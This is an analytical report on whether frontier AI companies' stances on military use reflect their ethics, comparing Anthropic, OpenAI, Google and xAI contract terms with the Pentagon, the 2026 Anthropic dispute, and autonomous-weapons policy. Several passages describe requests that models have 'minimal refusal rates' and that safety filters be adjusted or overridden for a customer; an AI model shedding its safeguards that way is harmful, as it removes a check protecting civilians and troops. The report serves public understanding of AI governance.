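# Do AI companies' stances on military use show how ethically they behave relative to others?

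## The claim to be tested and the background it needs

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta are among the best known. Several of them sell to armed forces. Some also publicly refuse to supply certain military applications, above all fully autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision. Companies often present such a refusal as a red line: a use they will not permit, whatever the customer offers or threatens. The most prominent case is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which in February 2026 rejected a demand from the US Department of Defense to give up two such lines. (Since 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War; "the Pentagon" covers both names.)

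People tend to give a company credit for more than a single refusal like this, because they take it as a sign of how the company behaves in general. They assume that a company that refuses a military application behaves more ethically than a competitor would in its place. That may be true, but the claim is vaguer than it looks, partly because it is unclear which competitor is meant.

### Better than whom

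The simplest baseline is a company's actual competitors. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all done business with the Pentagon, so one can compare the terms they accepted. Contracts, public statements and reported deployments are good evidence of what each company accepted, but weaker evidence of why the companies differ. A company with small military sales, or with engineers who would quit over a weapons deal, may refuse terms that an equally scrupulous competitor would accept.

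The words "in its place" point to a harder comparison, with a replacement competitor, meaning the company that would hold the same position if this one did not. Since nobody can observe that company, one has to estimate who would have had Anthropic's contracts, classified access and market share if Anthropic had never existed, and how that company would have acted under the same pressures. If it would have signed, the refusal sets Anthropic apart. But if almost any company in that position would have refused, because its staff and customers expected it to, the refusal mostly reflects the position and is hardly any evidence about Anthropic. The comparison also involves results, because a company can refuse where its replacement would have agreed and still change nothing if the military can buy the same service elsewhere.

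AI companies can also be compared with industries known for misconduct, such as tobacco and oil. This is a lower standard, which a company can meet while behaving no better than its direct competitors. Evidence for one of these comparisons does not establish the others. For example, showing that one company refused to sign an agreement that another signed does not show what a replacement would have done.

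### What makes a weapon autonomous

The kill chain is the military term for the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. How autonomous a weapon is depends on how much of that sequence a person still controls. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank candidates, time the shot, and steer to impact by itself. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person watches and can stop, because they need no human decision to fire.

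Academic writers describe the same range by the human's position in relation to a decision loop. A human "in" the loop must approve the engagement. A human "on" the loop supervises it and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a summer 2026 article, matches the two vocabularies roughly as follows.

| Pentagon category | Human role | Example | Senior review under Directive 3000.09 |
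|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | In the loop: selects the target or specific target group | Anduril's Altius drone, as its operators reportedly use it | No |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | On the loop: can intervene and stop the attack | The same drone, as Anduril has marketed it | Yes, except for certain defensive uses against equipment |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | None after activation | Russia's V2U, according to Ukrainian intelligence | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

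The Altius appears twice because the same hardware can be used under different rules. According to Just Security, the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril, a US weapons company, has advertised it with an operator on the loop. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage. An AI company that refuses to supply "fully autonomous weapons" is therefore refusing, in part, a way of operating a weapon, which the customer may be able to change after delivery.

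The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also blurs the boundary. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that a reconnaissance flight spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Just Security points out that the definition does not settle whether the swarm may now hunt the tanks one by one. If it may, humans have rather little control over the choice of target, though the weapon may still count as semi-autonomous.

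In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could already find and destroy radar emitters without an operator selecting them. Just Security infers that the US military does not currently authorize any offensive fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has never said so directly. An American company's refusal therefore mostly concerns future weapons. The Pentagon is preparing for more of them. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports plans for a new command to speed up the use of drones and robotic systems across the armed forces, with initial operations due by October 1, 2027.

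### Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a ban

US law does not require the Pentagon to keep a human in the loop when weapons use force, though many people believe it does. If the law already prohibited fully autonomous weapons, a company's refusal to help build them would add little. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons mainly requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. "Appropriate" has no formal definition. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right level depends on the setting.

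The directive adds a review procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and will otherwise stop or prompt for further input. They also check the test plans or results and the legal review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or drones against incoming equipment such as missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

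The official responsible for the policy told Breaking Defense in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had made the same point about the earlier version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the 2023 revision, was still correcting the misunderstanding two years later in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), subtitled "No Human-in-the-Loop Required". Human Rights Watch (2023), a critic of the policy, observed that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", although the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

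Two gaps in the Department of Defense directive matter especially for AI companies. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or non-weapon autonomous systems, so a language model that ranks targets or drafts strike plans at a headquarters may well fall outside it.

The Pentagon can also rewrite the policy. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered it to issue an update within 90 days of June 5, 2026. The public record doesn't make clear whether it met that deadline, but the 2023 text was in force when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out. Under the same memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the hurry might affect troops' safety, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous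 weapons policy* (2026).

Congress has considered firmer rules. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, described a provision to keep lethal force under human authority, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported progress in committee that summer. In the autumn, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to put robust limits in the annual defense bill. A treaty looks more distant. According to Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, the United States and Russia looked set in November 2026 to oppose even opening negotiations on binding rules.

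This background matters because of the any-lawful-use clause, a contract term at the center of the 2026 dispute that lets the government use a model for any purpose it regards as legal. Since the directive doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, such a clause can leave room for them, and the supplier's own restrictions are then one of the few limits set from outside the government.

### How a general-purpose model reaches a military

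Companies do not build models like Claude or GPT as weapon parts, and the models can reach soldiers either directly from the developer or through other companies. Under a direct contract, the developer and the military agree on terms, and the developer can write its limits into them. A cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft can instead host the model on servers approved for government work, where agencies buy access much as they buy storage. A contractor such as Palantir can also build the model into its own software, whose users may never deal with the developer. These arrangements often overlap. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business announced that they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's servers. The more companies there are between the developer and the user, the harder it usually is for the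 developer to learn what the model is doing, let alone stop it.

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced direct contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, though that amount was not guaranteed. According to CDAO (2025), the contracts were meant to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which AI carries out multi-step tasks with some independence. Breaking Defense (2025) presented this as the office's next step after its work on generative AI, which produces text or images on request. The announcement also listed places where military staff could already use commercial models, including an Army workspace that runs on Ask Sage's software and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining battlefield data and managing targets.

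Few official details of the four deals were public until the news site The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found that the companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and the prototypes became the basis for AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. All four agreements also provided for the company and the military to share information with each other. Anthropic, later known for its refusal, began with much the same kind of deal as its competitors, with the same office, on the same day and under the same ceiling, which allows an unusually fair comparison between them.

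It also matters where the model runs. Frontier models need large banks of specialized chips, so militaries run them in data centers, including on classified cloud networks, and users connect remotely. A drone carries a small processor and can lose its connection to jamming, so the software that guides it through the last seconds of an attack has to run on board. That software is usually a far smaller program built to recognize images. A company that confines its model to the cloud therefore keeps it off the munition, but the model can still be part of the kill chain by sorting intelligence, proposing targets, planning the strike and assessing the damage. Just Security expects this to make definitions that focus on a single weapon harder to apply, since autonomy may come to lie in the network that connects many weapons.

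### A stance is not yet conduct

Anthropic has refused one military use of Claude while supporting others. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that it would not let Claude power fully autonomous weapons, saying that today's models are not reliable enough. Amodei also called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defense of democracy, offered to work with the Pentagon on making fully autonomous ones more reliable, and said that Claude was already used extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

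An analyst might use a model of this kind to turn surveillance reports into a list of likely targets, with an officer approving each entry within a few seconds. A person has selected every target, so no fully autonomous weapon is involved and the company has kept to the exact wording of its promise. The model may still have had more influence than the officer on who was killed. Conversely, a company could accept every lawful use, and the military might use its model only to schedule truck repairs. Judging either company by its stance alone would give the wrong idea of its part in the killing.

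For that reason the checks cover what companies said before what they did. They start with the exact wording of each company's refusal, since a narrow refusal deserves credit only for what it covers. The next checks are what competitors did when the Pentagon asked them for the same thing, and what each company lost by refusing, because a company that loses nothing could have almost any motive. Deployments and the models' behavior follow, and then whether a refusal predicts how a company acts later and in other fields. All of this needs to come before the questions of whether refusing was right, which the Pentagon disputes, and whether it changed anything. The last checks are comparisons with tobacco and then oil companies, followed by a verdict on the whole claim.

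## Read exactly what each company refuses

The public mostly hears a company's stance on military use as a phrase such as "no autonomous weapons", but the text behind it is longer and can be much weaker. Five questions help compare these texts. Which use does the company bar? Which customers does the limit bind, and which people does it protect? Does it rest on a usage policy, a contract term or a technical safeguard? Who decides whether someone has broken it? What would end it?

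The third question matters because the instruments fail in different ways. A company can rewrite its usage policy on its own, and a large customer may negotiate an exemption. A contract term binds the customer, but the company usually has to enforce it after a violation, by complaining, suing or leaving. Safeguards such as trained refusals and classifiers (separate programs that screen requests or answers) can stop a forbidden request as it arrives, if the company still controls them and they correctly identify the request. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), a legal analysis by a scholar of government procurement, argues that enforcement in practice depends more on these technical controls than on the contract. Tillipman adds that when a contractor such as Palantir sits between the developer and the military, the developer's own agreement with the government may not fully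 determine how soldiers use the model.

No company has published its whole contract with the Pentagon. This section relies on company statements, excerpts that companies chose to release, press reports, and heavily redacted government documents.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

In statements on February 26 and 27, 2026, Anthropic supported every lawful national security use of Claude except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei described these weapons as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets.

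Each adjective narrows the refusal. Refusing "fully" autonomous weapons does not cover the partially autonomous weapons that Amodei endorsed, and probably does not cover operator-supervised weapons, although the Pentagon classes those as autonomous. Refusing "mass domestic" surveillance does not cover surveillance of particular Americans or of anyone abroad, and Amodei expressly supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Neither exception covers planning a strike or ranking targets for an officer to approve. Anthropic also did not claim a say over missions. Amodei wrote that the military makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

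It is less clear which document set these limits. Amodei wrote that the two uses had never been "included in our contracts", which could mean that the contracts prohibited them or only that they did not list them. The blogger thezvi makes the stronger claim, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, that the earlier contract explicitly prohibited domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without a human in the kill chain. Even that wording leaves room for interpretation, since an officer who approves a search area in the morning is arguably in the kill chain of a drone that picks its own target in the afternoon. thezvi also writes that classifiers could block requests or flag them for later analysis, and that Anthropic engineers working with the customer could monitor queries. It is unknown whether the contract guaranteed this access or the Pentagon merely allowed it.

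Anthropic's general usage policy is a poor guide to what it refuses the military. The policy prohibits using Claude to develop or design weapons, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, the company was reportedly willing to adapt the policy for the Pentagon. The two exceptions are the limits it kept when it made that offer. The 2025 contract documents that Biddle obtained also support this. All four companies, including Anthropic, agreed to language about refining their models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". This does not contradict Amodei, because an autonomous system need not be a weapon, but it does mean that Anthropic was refusing only some uses within a field it had agreed to work in.

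Tillipman reports that Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions and the power to enforce them itself. Who judges a breach is probably the most important difference between Anthropic's position and the terms its competitors accepted, and it's easy to miss when comparing only the lists of forbidden uses.

### Does "not reliable enough" mean "not yet"?

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) briefly gives a different reason for each exception. It says that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. It also says that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

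As models improve, the reliability objection gets weaker but the surveillance objection gets stronger, because Amodei worries that AI will be too good at surveillance. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model could combine millions of them into a full picture of anyone's life.

A skeptic can therefore say that the refusal on weapons only means "not yet", and Amodei's statement largely supports this reading. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", said that AI isn't reliable enough for them "today", and offered joint research to improve them, which the Pentagon had not accepted. A company that thought such weapons were wrong in themselves would be unlikely to offer to help improve them. The refusal is good evidence that the company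 is cautious about what its product can reliably do, but weak evidence that it morally objects to machines that choose whom to kill.

One part of Amodei's statement fits this reading less well. He added that, without proper oversight, these weapons cannot be relied on to show the judgment of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails do not exist. Better engineering alone might not meet that condition. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a concern of this kind. Soldiers sometimes refuse an illegal order, such as an order to shoot at protesters, and a robotic force that obeys every command removes that check on a would-be strongman. A perfectly reliable weapon would make the problem worse. Amodei's wording comes close to this argument but does not make it, and the next day's statement mentioned only reliability.

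So "not yet" is a fair description of the weapons exception, though not of the surveillance one. The weapons refusal still had substance, because the Pentagon wanted permission now and Anthropic withheld it. The bigger weakness is that Anthropic gave no test for when the technology would be ready, such as an error rate, an outside evaluator or a description of adequate guardrails. The company would decide that itself, and outsiders would struggle to tell an honest technical judgment from a commercial one. A categorical promise would be clearer but not necessarily more durable. Google once had a flat ban on technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people, and dropped it in 2025.

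### OpenAI's ban has a condition attached

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems. This looks stricter than Anthropic's position because it has an extra item and omits the word "fully" before "autonomous weapons."

The contract language that OpenAI published with the list is narrower. Its opening clause lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes". The contract then bars using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Similarly, the red line on high-stakes decisions covers only those for which the same rules already require a human's approval.

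OpenAI's clause bars the model from directing an autonomous weapon only where some other rule already requires human control, whereas a plain ban would cover every case. The main such rule is Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate" human judgment. The Congressional Research Service explains that this does not mean manual control of the weapon. A commander who assesses the area and decides to deploy the weapon has exercised judgment, and the weapon can then operate by itself.

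Suppose an attack drone has passed the Pentagon's senior review, and a commander launches it to hunt vehicles within a set area. Policy does not require human control over which vehicle it strikes, so the clause does not stop an OpenAI model from making that choice. The clause may apply to very few weapons, or to none.

The next sentence of the contract cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, and notes that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must undergo rigorous testing before deployment. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, an article for the AI company Answer.AI, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) read this as describing Pentagon policy without adding an obligation. Even if it is binding, it sets conditions for using AI in autonomous weapons, which implies that such use is possible. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI quoted in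 the article, concludes that the only restriction beyond obeying the law is obeying Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change.

OpenAI still described the contract in the broader terms of its red lines. In September, a spokesperson told Biddle that the signed agreement rules out using the company's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Unless an unpublished clause goes further than the published one, that overstates what the contract prohibits.

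### The surveillance wording is stronger, with gaps

On surveillance, OpenAI's first published text prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but tied that ban to a list of existing legal authorities. Critics objected that much of what people fear is legal. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that agencies are allowed to buy data from brokers, and that letting AI analyze it in bulk could amount to mass surveillance. Axios' *Scoop*, a report on the renegotiation that followed, pointed out that the phrase "private information" would have left purchased location, browsing and financial data unprotected.

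On March 2, OpenAI announced additional language that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. It records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with commercially acquired data, which addresses Amodei's own example. On paper this goes further than Anthropic's exception, which covers only "mass" surveillance, so it should protect individual Americans too. OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services. When Axios reported the additions, the parties had not yet formally signed them.

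Tillipman worries most about the word "intentionally". If an analyst asks the model to map a foreign network's contacts, the answer might include detailed profiles of several hundred Americans. The Pentagon could call those profiles incidental because the analyst was looking for foreigners. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* cites a 2013 precedent, in which the Director of National Intelligence denied under oath that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, adding "Not wittingly". Leaked files soon showed that the NSA routinely collected such data.

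The published text also doesn't define "surveillance." Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would apply the word to dossiers that a model compiles from federal and commercial databases. He also did not believe that the contract excludes the NSA. Carson co-founded a political action committee that Anthropic partly funds. OpenAI could settle at least the last point about the NSA by publishing the clause, but its head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, told a questioner on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

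### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI argues that its contract language and other layers of protection together give its agreement more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. If thezvi's account is right, Anthropic's earlier arrangement had comparable layers, so OpenAI's claim is hard to accept without seeing both contracts. The other layers could still, in principle, enforce a ban that the clause lacks.

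OpenAI says that its models will run only in the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. Running only in the cloud does rule out some fully autonomous weapons, since a jammed drone can't reach a remote data center. But others remain possible, because, as a guest post on Astral Codex Ten points out, a model in the cloud can steer a weapon over a data link, much as a human pilot steers a drone from another continent.

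More depends on OpenAI's "safety stack", the safeguards it runs around the model. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over these, can update its classifiers, and can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. Tillipman considers the stack perhaps the most meaningful protection in the deal. Unlike a lawsuit, it could block a forbidden use before any harm occurs.

But the contract also permits all lawful purposes, and OpenAI has not published the term that would settle which provision prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful request. A January memo by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". Tillipman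 takes this to mean that the government tolerates the safeguards without being bound by them. In early March, Fortune described the technical enforcement as something OpenAI still planned to build.

As for cleared staff, a contract document of February 27 confirms that OpenAI will embed engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. According to Biddle's account of the document, they will help government employees set up and use the system. They may notice misuse without having the authority to stop it. The document's "System Oversight" section might show whether they have that authority, but the government redacted all of it. The papers released so far for Google and xAI contain no such section, but that is weak evidence that their contracts lack one, since The Intercept was still waiting for the companies' classified-network contracts.

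Finally, OpenAI argues that a later change in the law would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". Mulligan said that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at signing. Howard and Versweyveld reply that American courts normally read such phrases to mean the law at the time of performance. They cite *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), in which savings banks had agreed to comply with all applicable regulations. On their reading, the Supreme Court took this to mean that the banks had to follow the rules as they changed.

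Several of their precedents fit less well because they concern promises that a later law made illegal or unenforceable. A looser weapons policy would not make it illegal for the Pentagon to stay within the old limits, and any customer can agree to use a product less freely than the law allows. Their point about the wording is stronger. Parties who want a contract to keep applying the law as it stood on a given date can write an explicit "freezing clause", and OpenAI's published excerpts contain none. The dated reference to the directive gives OpenAI some support, but only for the sentence in which it appears.

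The argument over freezing also matters less than it seems to for fully autonomous weapons, because the policy OpenAI says it froze already allows them. A freeze might still preserve the 2023 testing standard. President Trump's June memorandum, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, ordered a revision of the directive to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if the revision compresses testing. If it does, the Pentagon would still have to meet the older standard for OpenAI's models under OpenAI's reading, but not under the critics' reading.

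During an operation, the Pentagon would be the first to interpret the contract and the law, and perhaps the only one to do so in time to prevent a prohibited use. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but as Tillipman observes, the prohibited use would already have happened by then. The agreement may also fall outside the usual procurement rules, in which case OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated.

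### The "minimal refusal rates" document

OpenAI's case depends heavily on its own safeguards, so one document has attracted particular attention. In September 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported on papers from the site's lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records. One, a contract version numbered P00003, requires the company to deliver "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version numbered P00003.

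OpenAI denies ever agreeing to such language. Its spokesperson said that the document appears to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

The government's handling of the document makes these denials harder to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard that answer. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. The Intercept had not received it when it published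 its article.

The Intercept has been suing OpenAI since 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. That conflict of interest is a reason to read its framing with some care, but it doesn't discredit the document or the lawyer's reversal.

Both sides' accounts are consistent with the Pentagon having asked for the wording. OpenAI calls the text a draft "proposed by the Department". It is unclear whether OpenAI accepted it for a time in February, because the word "active" does not rule out an earlier version that was later replaced. The February 27 update has the same heading on testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government redacted the text under it.

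The phrase's practical meaning is also unclear. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, told The Intercept that it probably refers to a model with few or no safeguards. It could also refer to a model that drops some refusals but still blocks autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, which is a lawful task for a military planner. Only the full text could show which reading is correct. Under either reading, a request for minimal refusals is hard to reconcile with a supplier's full discretion over what its model refuses.

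### Google's "should not", and the terms nobody has seen

Google's April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon shows how much can depend on a verb. The contract, as quoted in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, permits any lawful governmental purpose. But it adds that the system is not meant for, and "should not" serve, mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons, expressly including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control.

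This wording covers more than what Anthropic or OpenAI wrote about weapons because it names target selection, but it is the weakest restriction of the three. Bullock explains that "should not", unlike "shall not" or "will not", creates no enforceable obligation. The wording also repeats the vague term "appropriate" from the Pentagon's directive. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, added that appropriate oversight need not involve a person between identifying a target and ordering fire. The sentence can also be read as applying the oversight condition to surveillance, which would make mass surveillance of Americans acceptable with enough oversight.

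The agreement also gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google has apparently agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, as the technology news site The Information first reported. OpenAI, by contrast, claims control of its safeguards. A Google spokesperson said in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* that the company remains committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight", but this only repeats the contract's condition.

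*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a proposal for firmer wording. Turner, then a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, sent the 25-page document to its chief executive before the deal. It would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing missile defense. An internal body would have reviewed contracts, and a yearly report to the company's AI staff would have disclosed any case in which leaders overrode that body. Turner, who resigned over the outcome, says senior policy staff never evaluated the proposal. It is unclear whether the Pentagon would have accepted such terms.

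There is less evidence about xAI. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the company had agreed to terms similar to Google's "any lawful purpose" language. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, among the eight, and says the deals permit "lawful operational use". No clause restricting weapons or surveillance is public. Altman predicted that xAI would in effect tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want", but that is a competitor's guess and doesn't show what the contract says. Meta was not among the eight, and any terms it has for supplying the military, beyond its general policies, are unknown.

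| Company | What it bars | Whom the limit covers | Instrument | Who judges a breach | What could end the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: weapons | Fully autonomous weapons | The Pentagon as customer | Contract prohibition, which the Pentagon refused to keep; safeguards in the earlier deployment | Reportedly Anthropic | Reliable models and proper oversight, with no stated test |
| Anthropic: surveillance | Mass domestic surveillance | Protects Americans only | Same as for weapons | Reportedly Anthropic | No stated condition |
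| OpenAI: weapons | Independently directing autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | The Pentagon as customer | Contract; cloud-only deployment; OpenAI's safeguards and staff | The Pentagon under the contract; OpenAI through its safeguards, if it controls them | A change in Pentagon policy, though OpenAI disputes this |
| OpenAI: surveillance | Intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Protects US persons and nationals; Pentagon intelligence agencies need a new agreement | Contract additions of March 2; OpenAI's safeguards and staff | Same as for weapons | A new agreement, or a new official reading of the law |
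| Google | Nothing enforceable; autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance "should not" happen without appropriate oversight | The Pentagon as customer, for classified work | Contractual statement of intent; adjustable filters | The government | A government decision or request |
| xAI | No known limit beyond the law | Unknown | Any-lawful-use terms; text unpublished | Presumably the government | A change in the law |
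| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

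## What competitors did when asked for the same thing

In 2026 the Pentagon asked several AI developers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused. OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed, though the details of their terms differ. Because the request was the same, outsiders can roughly compare the companies' answers. The comparison is only rough because the companies answered at different times, from different positions, and with different knowledge of what would happen if they refused.

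### The order of events

The general demand dates from January 9, 2026, when Defense Secretary Hegseth told the department in a memo to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The memo formally reopened Anthropic's contract, according to *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, an account from AEI, a Washington think tank. But the Pentagon had already told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions in the fall of 2025, while the two were discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic gave up all but two of them.

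Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" those concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* described two threats beyond losing the $200 million contract. Hegseth might designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, which would shut its products out of covered military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable.

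Anthropic refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI announced an agreement that day.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Fall 2025 | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to drop all restrictions on Claude; Anthropic keeps two |
| January 9, 2026 | Hegseth orders any-lawful-use terms for all AI contracts |
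| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth announce their measures against Anthropic; OpenAI announces its agreement |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk, under two separate laws |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| March 26 | Judge Lin temporarily blocks the measures before her court |
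| April 8 | The appeals court in Washington leaves the other designation in force |
| April 27 | Google signs an agreement for classified work |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

By early May, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had also accepted terms similar to OpenAI's, as Nolan reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Nolan places xAI's deal after Anthropic's break with the Pentagon but gives no date.

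The useful comparison is between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which all develop frontier models and received similar Pentagon contracts in July 2025. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon add less because Nvidia mainly sells chips and the other two are involved largely as cloud providers. An any-lawful-use clause is a smaller concession for a company that was never going to police how customers use a model.

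### What Anthropic said in private

A company that presents itself as principled in public might bargain differently in private. Anthropic's lawsuits made it possible to check by revealing the emails that Amodei exchanged with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, between December 4, 2025 and March 4, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, an article for the technology site The Next Web, found that Amodei's position stayed consistent. He ruled out fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on all lawful uses.

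Anthropic's private and public reasons mostly match too. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, which Anthropic later said in public. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable. That offer is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's charge that Anthropic was trying to seize a veto over military operations, since a company seeking such power would not normally offer to leave.

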